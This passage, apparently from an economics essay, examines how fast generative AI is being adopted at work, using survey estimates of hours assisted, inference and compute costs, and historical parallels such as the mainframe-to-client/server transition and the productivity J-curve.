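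Most of AI's lead over the computer came from use outside work. In the revised paper, which combines the surveys of August and November 2024, Bick and colleagues find that 34 percent of adults used AI outside work after two years, while only 5 percent used a computer at home after three. Use at work was nearly equal, at 27 percent for AI and 25 percent for computers. Bick and colleagues first described AI adoption at work as equally fast as the PC's, but they call it faster in the version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* published in *Management Science* in 2026.

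The result also depends on the start date. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from that year would make computer adoption look even slower. The economists say they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The wording of the 1984 question makes adoption look faster, because it asked about computers in general. It would therefore also have counted clerks at terminals wired to a mainframe, who could have been doing the same work before IBM sold its first PC.

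Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison because computers were expensive while chatbots cost little or nothing, and because a count of users leaves out how many hours they spend with the technology. Bick and colleagues themselves note the difference in price, and add that PCs were hard to carry while many AI products need no technical skill. For these reasons, they say, equal adoption at work does not imply equal benefits.

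The objection about price is right about the value of AI. Someone who bought a computer in 1984 must have expected it to be worth its price, but someone who opens a free chatbot need only expect it to be worth a few minutes. The low price also removed a friction, though, so the objection supports the other side of the argument about delay. The AI Futures Project claims that AI spreads faster because people don't have to buy equipment first, and the large gap in use outside work is what one would expect if that were true.

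The objection about hours is harder to settle, because the government did not ask people in 1984 how long they spent at their computers. Use was more concentrated then. More than half of workers used a computer in three broad groups of occupations, and fewer than a tenth did in two others, whereas between 15 and 50 percent of workers in every group used AI in 2024. Many of the early computer users were secretaries, who may well have spent most of the day at a keyboard. If so, the computer in 1984 was used more heavily than AI was in 2024, but in fewer jobs.

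### From 40 percent of adults to half a percent of hours

For AI the hours are available, at least roughly. Two steps lead from 39.4 percent of adults to a few percent of working hours.

The first step is to leave out people who use AI only at home or who have no job. That leaves the 28.0 percent of workers who use it for work, or the 24.2 percent who did so in the previous week. The other 76 percent of workers contributed no hours that week.

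The second step is to count days and minutes. On the days they used AI at work, about a quarter of users spent an hour or more on it, half spent between 15 minutes and an hour, and the rest spent less. Since people chose from ranges, Bick and colleagues worked out the least and the most time each answer could mean. For example, a person might work 40 hours over five days and use AI on some of those days, but not all, for 15 to 60 minutes a day. That could mean as little as 15 minutes on a single day, or 0.6 percent of the week, and as much as 59 minutes on each of four days, or nearly 10 percent. Adding up everybody's lower figures gives 0.5 percent of all hours worked in the country, and adding up the higher ones gives 3.5 percent.

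A further calculation turns hours into output. If AI assists a share h of all hours and raises output in those hours by a proportion g, then

gain in labour productivity = h × g

The economists set g at 25 percent, roughly the middle of the gains found in five studies of people doing particular tasks. The gains were 14 percent for workers with a conversational assistant, about 25 percent for consultants, 40 percent for professionals doing writing tasks, and 26 and 56 percent for programmers. Multiplying 0.5 and 3.5 percent by 0.25 gives 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points.

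The economists call the choice of 25 percent somewhat arbitrary and the calculation extremely speculative. The consultants, for instance, worked on tasks that the researchers had selected as suitable for AI. Ordinary workers probably also start with the tasks where AI helps most, so later hours of use would probably bring smaller gains. Better models would tend to increase those gains.

### The same calculation in 2026

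Bick and colleagues have repeated the survey every quarter, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results in FRED, its economic database. The figures below come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and from Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The first two rows begin in the third quarter of 2024, and the other two begin at about the same time.

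| Measure | Start of series | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved by AI | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Bick, Blandin and Deming now publish the midpoint between their lower and upper bounds for the share of work hours assisted by generative AI (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). After August 2024, they also changed the survey's answer options, so the original estimate of 0.5 to 3.5 percent does not belong to the same series. Slides from November 2025, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025), give bounds of 2.0 and 8.1 percent for that year. The change in the questionnaire accounts for part of the apparent rise in the upper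 bound from 3.5 to 8.1 percent.

With the 2026 midpoint and the same assumed gain, the calculation gives 6.3 × 0.25, or about 1.6 percentage points of labour productivity. The 2025 bounds give a range of 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points.

A second estimate does not need the assumed 25 percent. Since November 2024, Bick and colleagues have asked users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. In the first round, the reported savings came to 1.4 percent of all working hours. The economists weighted the hours by wages, because AI users earn more than average, which raised the figure to 1.9 percent. They then multiplied by 0.57, an estimate of labour's share of costs in the work that AI affects, to get a potential gain of 1.1 percent. If the same proportions held in 2026, the 2.2 percent of hours now saved would imply a gain of about 1.7 percent.

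The two routes agree closely, but they are not independent, because both rely on the same people's memories of their week. Those memories may be unreliable. In the study that Patel raised with Amodei, experienced developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

Both results are also levels rather than yearly rates. A gain of 1.6 points over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared comes to a little under half a point a year. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports a similar recent pace, with the share of hours saved rising from 1.62 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16 percent a year later. Half a point a year is a substantial addition to productivity growth in a rich country, but it is far below a takeoff.

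Even these gains may not appear in the official statistics, because a worker who finishes early can enjoy the time instead of producing more, especially if her manager does not know. Bick and colleagues therefore call them potential gains.

### Are hours the right measure?

The AI Futures Project would not see these sums as a problem, because it considers hours a poor measure of importance and prefers to look at spending.

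The survey offers a partial test of whether short AI sessions often replace long stretches of work. If they did, people would report saving far more time than they spend with AI. In the second quarter of 2026, people reported saving 2.2 percent of working hours and using AI during 6.3 percent of them, or about 21 minutes saved per hour of use. An ordinary session therefore looks like the use of a helpful tool on an ordinary task. A few sessions could still matter a great deal, and AI could improve a decision without saving any time.

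The questions also suit the heaviest users poorly. Respondents report the time they spend actively using AI, which is a natural way to measure conversations with a chatbot. But a programmer who gives instructions to a coding agent, spends three hours in meetings and returns to a finished program might report ten minutes. The highest answer to the question about time saved is "more than 4 additional hours" a week, so someone who saved five hours gives the same answer as someone who saved thirty. People may also not notice the AI inside their other software, so the economists treat their adoption estimates as a lower bound.

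The AI Futures Project has a point about the extremes. If a few laboratories and software firms were already getting enormous benefits, a survey of 5,000 ordinary adults with a capped answer would barely detect it. But the project's members also argue that AI fits easily into many kinds of work, and ordinary workers are the right people to survey about that claim.

### Widespread but shallow

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a newer study by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), examines what ordinary workers do with AI. It uses a database, sponsored by the US Labor Department, that divides the work of the whole economy into some 2,000 activities, from preparing research reports to driving trucks. Nobody could answer questions about all of them, so the economists asked for each respondent's occupation and then showed the ten activities that the database ranks as most important in it. Respondents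 ticked the ones they performed, and AI users ticked the ones for which they regularly used AI. Nearly 14,000 workers took part between August 2025 and May 2026.

In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. Computer and information research scientists had the highest rate, at 87 percent, followed by information security analysts, at 85 percent. Animal caretakers had the lowest, at 5 percent. The economists call adoption widespread but shallow, because people use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of workers do. Rates were lower for single tasks than for whole occupations. About 40 percent of tasks had a rate above 20 percent, fewer than 3 percent had a rate above half, and none exceeded 70 percent. Reading documents for technical information had the highest rate, at 61 percent. For several tasks, including driving trucks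 and preparing treatment areas for patients, no respondent reported using AI.

A simple way to see the importance of depth is the formula that the economists use for AI's effect on output:

change in output = sum over all tasks of (task's share of work × share of workers using AI for it × gain when they do)

Suppose a fifth of the people who perform a task use AI for it. If the rest started using it and gained as much, the total gain in output from that task could be five times as large without any improvement in the technology. However, the rest might gain less, which may be why they have not started.

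In most tasks for which anybody uses AI, some workers use it and most do not, although all of them could open the same chatbot. This unevenness bears directly on friction. Patel argues that firms make little use of AI because the models are not yet good enough, but that does not easily explain why two people who do the same task in the same occupation make different choices.

According to the economists, a worker uses AI for a task when the gain exceeds the cost of adopting it. They split that cost into a part that everyone doing the task faces, a part specific to the worker, and a remainder. Confidential records are an example of the first part. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI at a rate of 16.8 percent, although a common measure of how much of their work AI could assist predicts 61 percent. Equitable Growth's summary attributes such shortfalls to privacy rules and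 the consequences of mistakes. By contrast, 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted rate. The economists think that people with freedom over how they work often find uses that nobody foresaw.

The friction for workers themselves seems to be mainly the time it takes to learn to use AI, which free copies do not shorten. Age, education and sex explain little of why some people use AI for more of their tasks than others do. Experience explains more, since workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more tasks. This alone is weak evidence for learning, because enthusiasts probably started earlier and would have used AI for more tasks anyway. But the economists also found that people whose jobs happen to suit AI are more likely to use it at home, as one would expect if they had learned at work and carried the skill with them.

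If learning holds people back, they should use AI more as they gain experience. The FRED Blog takes the rising totals as a sign that existing users are relying on AI more. But Bick and colleagues find that the average user's weekly hours with AI at work have been flat since November 2024, so the growth in hours has come mostly from new users. The average alone doesn't show why it is flat. Existing users may still be deepening their use while beginners, who use AI lightly, hold the average down, or agents may now do more during each minute of a user's attention.

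### Firms, accounts and revenue

Surveys of firms gave much lower figures than surveys of workers. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, as quoted by Bick and colleagues, 3.7 percent of firms used AI in December 2023 and 5.4 percent in February 2024. By August 2024, 28 percent of workers said they were using it for their jobs.

The two surveys count different things. The Bureau counts firms, so a bakery with four employees counts as much as a bank with 40,000. This lowers its adoption figure, because large firms use AI more. Bick and colleagues calculate that firm size cannot explain most of the gap, and conclude that people were using AI in firms that had not officially adopted it. That would fit the AI Futures Project's account of users who start using AI without waiting for a committee to approve it.

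The survey figures complicate the idea that workers adopted AI by going around their institutions. In August 2024, 27 percent of workers said their employer encouraged them to use AI. Of these, 82.9 percent used it, compared with only 7.1 percent of other workers. About four out of five people who used AI at work therefore had an employer who encouraged it, in many cases well before the firm would have told the Census Bureau that it used AI. The figures don't show whether encouragement or use came first, since an employer may start to encourage what its staff already do.

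The Bureau later changed its question from whether a business used AI in producing goods or services to whether it uses AI in any business function. A furniture maker that uses AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Rates from before and after the change therefore do not form a single series, and a jump between them is not evidence that adoption sped up. Neither version measures how many employees use AI or how much the firm has reorganized around it.

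OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users by December 2024. No outside auditor has to confirm that count, and someone who asked for one recipe counts the same as someone who used ChatGPT all week. The figure does show that hundreds of millions of people around the world met no serious obstacle to trying the product.

Revenue is better evidence that customers value what they get, because high use could be explained by AI being free. Curiosity alone is unlikely to explain the growth that Amodei reported for Anthropic, but his figures, which he gave in an interview, are also unaudited. OpenAI was also privately held in those years and did not have to publish audited accounts, so its revenue figures come from its executives and the press. Fast-growing companies often quote annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that took in 1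 billion dollars in December could then claim 12 billion, even if it had earned only 5 billion during the year.

Bick and colleagues' survey found that the share of American workers using AI for their jobs rose from 31.0 to 40.7 percent between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, while the average user's hours using it did not rise. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in roughly the same period. Some of that growth may have come from winning competitors' business or from customers abroad. Some probably came from heavy users such as programmers, whose agents use a lot of computing while the programmers do something else. To the extent that it did, spending is becoming concentrated among the heaviest users while everyone else continues at the earlier pace.

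### What each measure can show about friction

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who use AI | Whether price, equipment or access keeps people from starting | Whether AI has become part of how they work |
| Hours assisted and time saved | Whether typical use is deepening | Unattended work by agents, very large savings, or what people do with the time |
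| Use by occupation and task | Whether people who do the same work make different choices | Whether habit, rules or a small benefit explains the difference |
| Census rate for firms | Whether managers say the firm uses AI | How far use extends within the firm |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | Whether people can try it easily | What they use it for and for how long |
| Revenue of AI companies | Whether customers will pay | Whether it grows because models improve or because obstacles fall |

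The evidence that AI is exempt from the usual friction of adoption is strongest for access. People needed almost no new equipment to start using AI, and they started sooner than they had with computers. The evidence is much weaker for fitting AI to particular jobs. The hours a typical user spends with AI stayed flat for a year and a half, and most workers don't use it for most of their tasks.

Timing could help separate friction from missing capability. If weak models are the main obstacle, use should jump when a much better model arrives, whereas if people mainly need time to learn, it should climb steadily regardless of new releases. Since the end of 2024, the share of workers using AI has risen by 1.7 to 3.4 points every quarter, which looks more like learning. But each survey round covers about 3,500 workers, so sampling error alone can move the change between two quarters by more than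 2 points, enough to hide a modest jump or create the appearance of one. Better models have also arrived every few months, so a steady climb could be many small jumps.

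## What it costs to run AI on a large scale

Hundreds of millions of people could start using chatbots without buying equipment because technology companies had already bought it. The marginal cost of copying an AI model is low, but the claim that running one is also cheap needs checking, because every run uses that equipment.

Copying a model means copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. If they fill a terabyte, sending them over a ten-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes and costs almost nothing. Running the copy, which is called inference, costs more. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* lists processors, memory, electricity and computing time among the things inference uses. Training is an additional cost.

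While a data centre has idle chips, another hour of AI work costs the owner little beyond the electricity. Once all the chips are busy, the owner has to build more capacity to serve another customer without taking time from an existing one. Inference comes close to zero marginal cost, which Varian calls the ordinary case for information goods, only while there is spare capacity.

### An hour of an agent's work

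AI companies charge by the token, which PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes as a small chunk of text, usually a few letters or a short word. Reading a token costs less than writing one. An agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps, reads far more than it writes because at each step the model reads the record of the task so far.

Suppose that an agent takes 40 steps in an hour, and at each step reads 50,000 tokens and writes 5,000. It then reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs 4 dollars per million tokens read and 20 dollars per million written, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, so the hour costs

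2 × $4 + 0.2 × $20 = $12

The prices are real, but the usage is assumed, and an actual hour could easily use several times more or less. The choice of model matters just as much. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and compares models, listed the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a research paper that itemizes the AI work behind it, gives the rates for GPT-6 Sol. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* gives the price of the small model GPT-5.6 Luna.

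| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Cost of the assumed hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $16.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $12.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.64 |

These estimates are probably too high, because they assume the full price for text that the model has already processed. Providers cache this text and charge much less for it. OpenAI's discount is 90 percent. In the coding runs in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), between 90 and 94 percent of all tokens came from the cache. The agent's output made up about 3 percent of the tokens but at least half of the cost. If 90 percent of the input in the assumed hour came from the cache, GPT-6 Sol would cost a little under 3 dollars instead of 6.

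At 12 dollars an hour, the agent is cheap for a programmer's work but not for the average worker's. Patel put the world's wages at 50 trillion dollars a year. If 3.5 billion people share that and each works 2,000 hours a year, they earn an average of about 7 dollars an hour, which is less than the agent costs. A programmer who costs an employer 60 dollars an hour is five times as expensive as the agent.

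An hour of an agent's work need not be worth an hour of a person's. Employers care more about the cost of a result they can use:

cost per usable result = (c + r) / p

Here c is the inference cost of one attempt, r is the cost of a person's time to check it, and p is the share of attempts that are good enough. Suppose an attempt uses an hour of inference at 12 dollars, the programmer spends 20 minutes checking it, which costs 20 dollars, and half of the attempts succeed. A usable result then costs 64 dollars. If the programmer would have needed two hours to do the job alone, at a cost of 120 dollars, the agent is worth using.

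Free inference would cut the 64 dollars to 40. A model that succeeded in nine of ten attempts at the old price would cut it to about 36. With these invented but plausible numbers, the employer gains more from reliability than from a marginal cost of zero, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that customers pay for reliability.

### How fast prices are falling

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. PYMNTS, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost 20 dollars per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Across six benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch warned that the fastest drops were recent and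 might not last.

Price per token can be misleading because newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Halving the price saves nothing if the model uses twice as many tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. They estimated that the cost of achieving a given score fell roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

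The estimates are least certain for SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems and is the test that most resembles paid work. The price there fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year, but this estimate rests on only 13 data points. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated annual factor was 5.3, with an interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics it was 11.7, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9.

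Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold annual fall in price to better algorithms and a smaller part of the decline to cheaper hardware. The rest seems to come from competition, which forces sellers to accept thinner margins. Unlike thinner margins, better algorithms also increase the supply of AI work, because the same chips can do more.

The same paper finds that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even while the price of a given level of performance falls. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Anyone forecasting a drop-in remote worker therefore has to specify whether the job needs the best model or whether last year's performance is enough. If only the newest and most expensive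 model can do the job, the falling price of older capabilities doesn't yet help.

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. They counted the tokens used, as Gundlach and colleagues had, and at every date took the cheapest model that could reach a given score, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, answered GPQA Diamond questions at an average of 30 cents each. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

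Costs fall fastest for new capabilities. On average, the cost of achieving a given test score fell by 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reached it, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would reduce the cost about 75-fold and the second less than 5-fold. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports the economists' tentative explanation, which is that the first company to offer a capability can charge a premium until others catch up. Emberson and Roodman also warn that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, in which case the cost of useful work has fallen more slowly than the cost of test answers.

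Most customers do not switch to the cheapest model every few weeks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) comes closer to measuring prices across the whole market by combining 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. For comparison, a 13-fold fall is a fall of 92 percent. The two studies measure different things, since Zhu averages the price per token over the models on sale, while Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest way to reach each score.

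Zhu's estimate is uncertain. If six benchmarks that may have leaked into the models' training data are excluded, the decline was closer to 30 percent a year. Half the decline came in two months of 2025, when cheap and capable new models arrived, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent on 30 July, probably too late for the index to include. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to greater efficiency. Tom's Hardware reports that Luna at its highest setting now matches the score OpenAI's flagship had in March, at about a thirteenth of the price per token.

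Friction keeps some customers from saving money as AI gets cheaper. Zhu finds that the price of any one model fell by only about 7 percent a year, and that nearly all of the saving went to people who moved to a newer model. Moving takes work. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that a firm has to check that the new model performs as well and has no bugs or privacy problems. A bank that needs six months to approve a model will always pay roughly last year's price for the capability it gets.

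Zhu could not establish whether finished work is getting cheaper, which is what an employer would most like to know. The first version of the paper reported a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in a November 2026 revision. The calculation requires the number of tokens each model uses per task. Artificial Analysis had measured this only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same number for every earlier month. Two of the three resulting estimates rose and one fell, and all were compatible with no change. The estimates covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they do not contradict the 13-fold decline.

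### Chips, memory and power

Prices also don't show how much AI work is available to buy. The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and Amodei told Patel that it was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026. If that continued to grow about threefold a year, it would reach around 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. He put the cost at 10 to 15 billion dollars a year for each gigawatt and said he was doing the sums in his head.

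His estimate of $10 to $15 billion a year per gigawatt means that capacity drawing one kilowatt costs between $1.14 and $1.71 an hour. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for less than a tenth of that, and most of the rest goes on chips and buildings. Doubling the price of electricity would add less than $1.50 to the cost of the $12 hour. A missing grid connection is much more serious because chips produce nothing without power, so power affects when the work becomes available far more than it affects the cost.

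The economist Brad DeLong, in *"Agentic AI" Is a Bonfire of the Tokens*, says that chip-factory capacity, power grids and customers' token bills limit the use of agents. Memory is also a limit. Amodei said that it is hard to serve a model with a very long context (the text it can take into account at once) because the working record of that text has to stay in the chips' memory. Agents that work for hours build up long records, so memory can run short even where there are enough processors. Tom's Hardware reports that energy and computing hardware became much more expensive in 2026, as one would expect when buyers compete for too little of both.

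The supply of computing power is growing quickly. Clubic reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans 195 to 205 billion dollars of capital spending in 2026, partly on data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. It also estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

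In a simplified example, Amodei supposed that 50 billion dollars of computing for inference could support 150 billion dollars of revenue. At that ratio, an agent-hour priced at 12 dollars uses 4 dollars of computing. A gigawatt of capacity that costs 12.5 billion dollars a year could then supply about 3.1 billion agent-hours a year, equal to the hours of about 1.6 million full-time workers. By this rough calculation, the capacity under construction in 2026 would supply the hours of about 20 million full-time workers, or 10 million if half of it went to training. Caching could make each hour cheaper, which might raise the number to 40 million.

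Even 40 million is little more than 1 percent of the world's workers, so limited supply alone would rule out automating most office work in 2026, however good the models were. Supply is a weaker objection to forecasts for the end of the decade. If construction did reach 300 gigawatts in 2029 and half of that went to inference, AI could do the work of more than 200 million people even at 12 dollars an hour. That number would be higher with better algorithms and lower with more expensive models. Clubic cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the inference cost of a process run by agents could rise more than fivefold by 2028.

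### Ordering compute before the customers arrive

This construction depends on companies that are willing to pay for it a year or two in advance. Amodei fears bankruptcy if growth falls short because the orders would far exceed current revenue. Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about 10 billion dollars a year, and preparing for two more years of tenfold growth each year would mean ordering 1 trillion dollars of compute a year. He put the full commitment at 5 trillion dollars over five years.

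If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only 250 billion dollars, a quarter of the annual bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be 100 billion. Amodei said that even 800 billion would not save a company that had ordered so much. A company that orders too little loses sales, but survives to order more the next year. Because ordering too much is so much worse than ordering too little, a sensible buyer will order less than its best guess of demand.

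Smaller mistakes in predicting demand determine whether a company makes a profit. In Amodei's example, a company spends $100 billion on compute and plans to split it evenly between customers and research. If demand is lower than expected, the spare chips go to research and the company loses money. If demand is higher, the company profits but its researchers have fewer chips. Clubic also warns that better chips may come out before a company has recovered what it spent on the old ones.

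Patel was not persuaded. He said that if he had a real country of geniuses in a data centre, he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. He added that if banks or drug companies didn't want the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI, and that if a competitor bought a trillion dollars of compute a year, a company that bought less would fall behind. Amodei replied that research brings diminishing returns at that scale, that the world cannot produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027, and that the geniuses might arrive in 2028 instead.

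Patel's reply works only if the geniuses could earn money at once. A drug company founded by AI would still have to wait for its trials while payments on the data centre came due. Friction among customers also reduces the supply of AI, not only the demand for it. If AI companies expect hospitals and banks to adopt slowly, they order less compute. If hospitals and banks then adopt faster than expected, the additional chips will take another year or two to arrive. A forecast that treats slow adoption and scarce compute as separate delays leaves out this connection.

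### Cheap and scarce at the same time

Inference can be cheap relative to wages even when supply is limited. If an agent can do in an hour what a programmer does for 60 dollars, it is well worth 12 dollars an hour to the first firm that gets one, whether the world has enough compute for ten million agents or a billion. A shortage limits how many firms can have an agent, but it does not raise the cost of producing the work in existing data centres.

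A shortage can raise the price, though. If agents could replace many hours of programming that cost 60 dollars each, and there were too few agents to meet demand, firms would bid against one another until an agent cost nearly as much as the programmer. Prices of 12 dollars or less suggest that this has not happened, perhaps because present agents can't fully replace those hours. That would fit Patel's view that the models are not yet good enough. But AI companies may also be keeping prices low to win customers and rationing use in other ways. Xataka notes that many subscribers feel their monthly allowance runs out sooner with each new generation of models.

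The low cost of inference mainly supports forecasts about particular jobs. Once a model can do a well-paid task reliably, running costs are unlikely to stop firms from using it, and programming is an obvious early case. The limited supply of compute counts against forecasts that AI will take over most office work within a year or so of the first capable model. Companies would use the scarce compute for the work that pays best, and other work would have to wait until more capacity was built. A laboratory that owns or rents chips can put its own research first, so a shortage may delay that research much less than it delays customers.

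## How much organizations must change, and whether AI can do that work

A firm with enough computing power still has to choose tasks for its AI, connect the AI to the firm's records, and change the jobs of the people who used to do those tasks. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) call this work co-invention, because users complete what the inventors of a technology began.

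Co-invention matters most for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, which most industries use and which prompt further inventions in them. The maker of such a technology cannot know every customer's business. When an insurer moves its claims to a new computer system, its managers have to decide who sees which figures, who may approve a payment, and what happens to the clerks who used to carry the files. People who argue that AI is an exception expect this work to be small, or expect AI to do it.

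### The slow retreat of the mainframe

In the 1980s, large organizations kept their accounts, reservations and payrolls on mainframes, big central computers that ran nearly all their important programs. Users found these systems hard to work with, and even a simple question, such as which salespeople were behind a drop in sales in one region, could take a lot of effort to answer. Client/server computing was supposed to make this easier. Personal computers on people's desks (the clients) would handle data entry and simple analysis, while more powerful machines on the same network (the servers) would manage the databases. Technologists expected organizations to switch fairly quickly, since the change seemed to require only combining existing products skillfully.

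Bresnahan and Greenstein used survey records to follow 12,545 sites that had a mainframe in 1989, more than half of the large computing sites in the United States, through 1994. By then about 60 percent of the sites had added smaller computers that could act as servers, but only 15 percent had removed their last mainframe. The 60 percent figure is generous, because it counts every workstation or minicomputer that the computing department controlled. A stricter definition, based on the software the machines ran, gives 42 percent. All these shares may be somewhat low, since about 2,500 sites closed, moved their computing elsewhere or stopped answering the survey.

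The change affected mainframe sellers much sooner. Their customers met new needs with servers instead of bigger mainframes, so the sellers' revenue, profits and share prices fell sharply while most of the old machines were still running. A forecaster who watched only the computer industry's revenue would have greatly overestimated how far the change had gone.

Bresnahan and Greenstein found that the most complicated sites moved off mainframes later than simpler ones. The trade press had predicted the opposite, reasoning that complicated sites suffered most from the mainframe's faults and so had the most to gain. Sites that mainly did scientific calculations moved early, as did oil producers, chemical companies and makers of electrical equipment. Banks, insurers and local governments were late both to start and to finish, because their computers were bound up with the jobs of hundreds of people.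 The expected wait before starting differed by more than 25 percent between a typical scientific site and one that had written many complex business programs of its own.

Cheaper equipment could not have changed this order much. Hardware had historically made up only a fifth to a quarter of a large computing centre's budget. Packaged software helped with standard tasks, but no vendor sold a package that fitted a program one insurer had written for itself. Programmers who knew the new systems were also scarce and expensive.

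Bresnahan and Greenstein cautiously favor the explanation that the delay occurred because programmers had to learn how to rewrite their programs before doing so. Two popular explanations instead blamed IBM and its rivals for locking in their customers, or computing departments for protecting their own position. Sites with close ties to a mainframe vendor did start later, but they did not clearly finish later. Among complex sites, those with substantially more home-written software took 10 to 15 percent longer to start, which fits the second explanation, but they too finished no later than others. Software from small independent firms seems to have held sites back at the end, since many of those firms did not think it worthwhile to rewrite a niche product for the new machines.

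The study has weaknesses. Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred each site's complexity and potential gains from a list of its software, without measuring the gains. A bank also has more to lose than a geology department if its computers fail, so ordinary caution may explain some of the delay that looks like the result of co-invention. Early client/server tools were less reliable and secure than mainframes, so missing capability caused part of the delay. But the tools improved quickly, and the complicated sites still lagged.

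Co-invention is slow partly because it is hard to reuse. A company can sell one chip design tens of millions of times, but each organization has to fit the technology to its own habits. Bresnahan told Stanford News that making aeroplanes has more in common with making bicycles than Walmart has with Stanford. Firms can still learn from one another, especially when the firms with the most to gain go first and are similar to those that follow. In the move to client/server computing, engineers went first, and their experience was of limited use to banks.

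### The productivity J-curve

Co-invention also distorts the statistics people use to judge a technology's economic benefits. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how measured productivity first grows more slowly than true productivity, while firms build assets that statisticians do not count, and later grows faster.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. The firm takes five of them off production for a year to redesign its procedures around AI. Output falls from $10 million to $9.5 million with the same number of workers, so measured output per worker falls by 5 percent. But if the new procedures are worth what they cost, the firm has still produced $10 million in total, $9.5 million in goods and $500,000 in procedures.

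The next year, all 100 workers are back in production, and the new procedures raise output by 3 percent, to 10.3 million dollars. Measured output per worker rises by 8.4 percent, from 95,000 to 103,000 dollars, mostly because five people have returned to their old work. The rest is the return on the previous year's investment in the procedures, but a statistician who never counted them as an asset will credit it to greater efficiency.

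For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error in terms of total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that went into it. For a single kind of investment, their formula is

g* − g = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here g* is the true growth of productivity and g is the measured growth. I is the quantity invested, z is its purchase price per unit, and Y is total output, so zI/Y is the share of output that goes into this investment. λ is the value of one unit once it is in place, including the unmeasured work that went with it. g_I is the growth rate of the investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock. With several kinds of investment, the total error is the sum of the errors from each.

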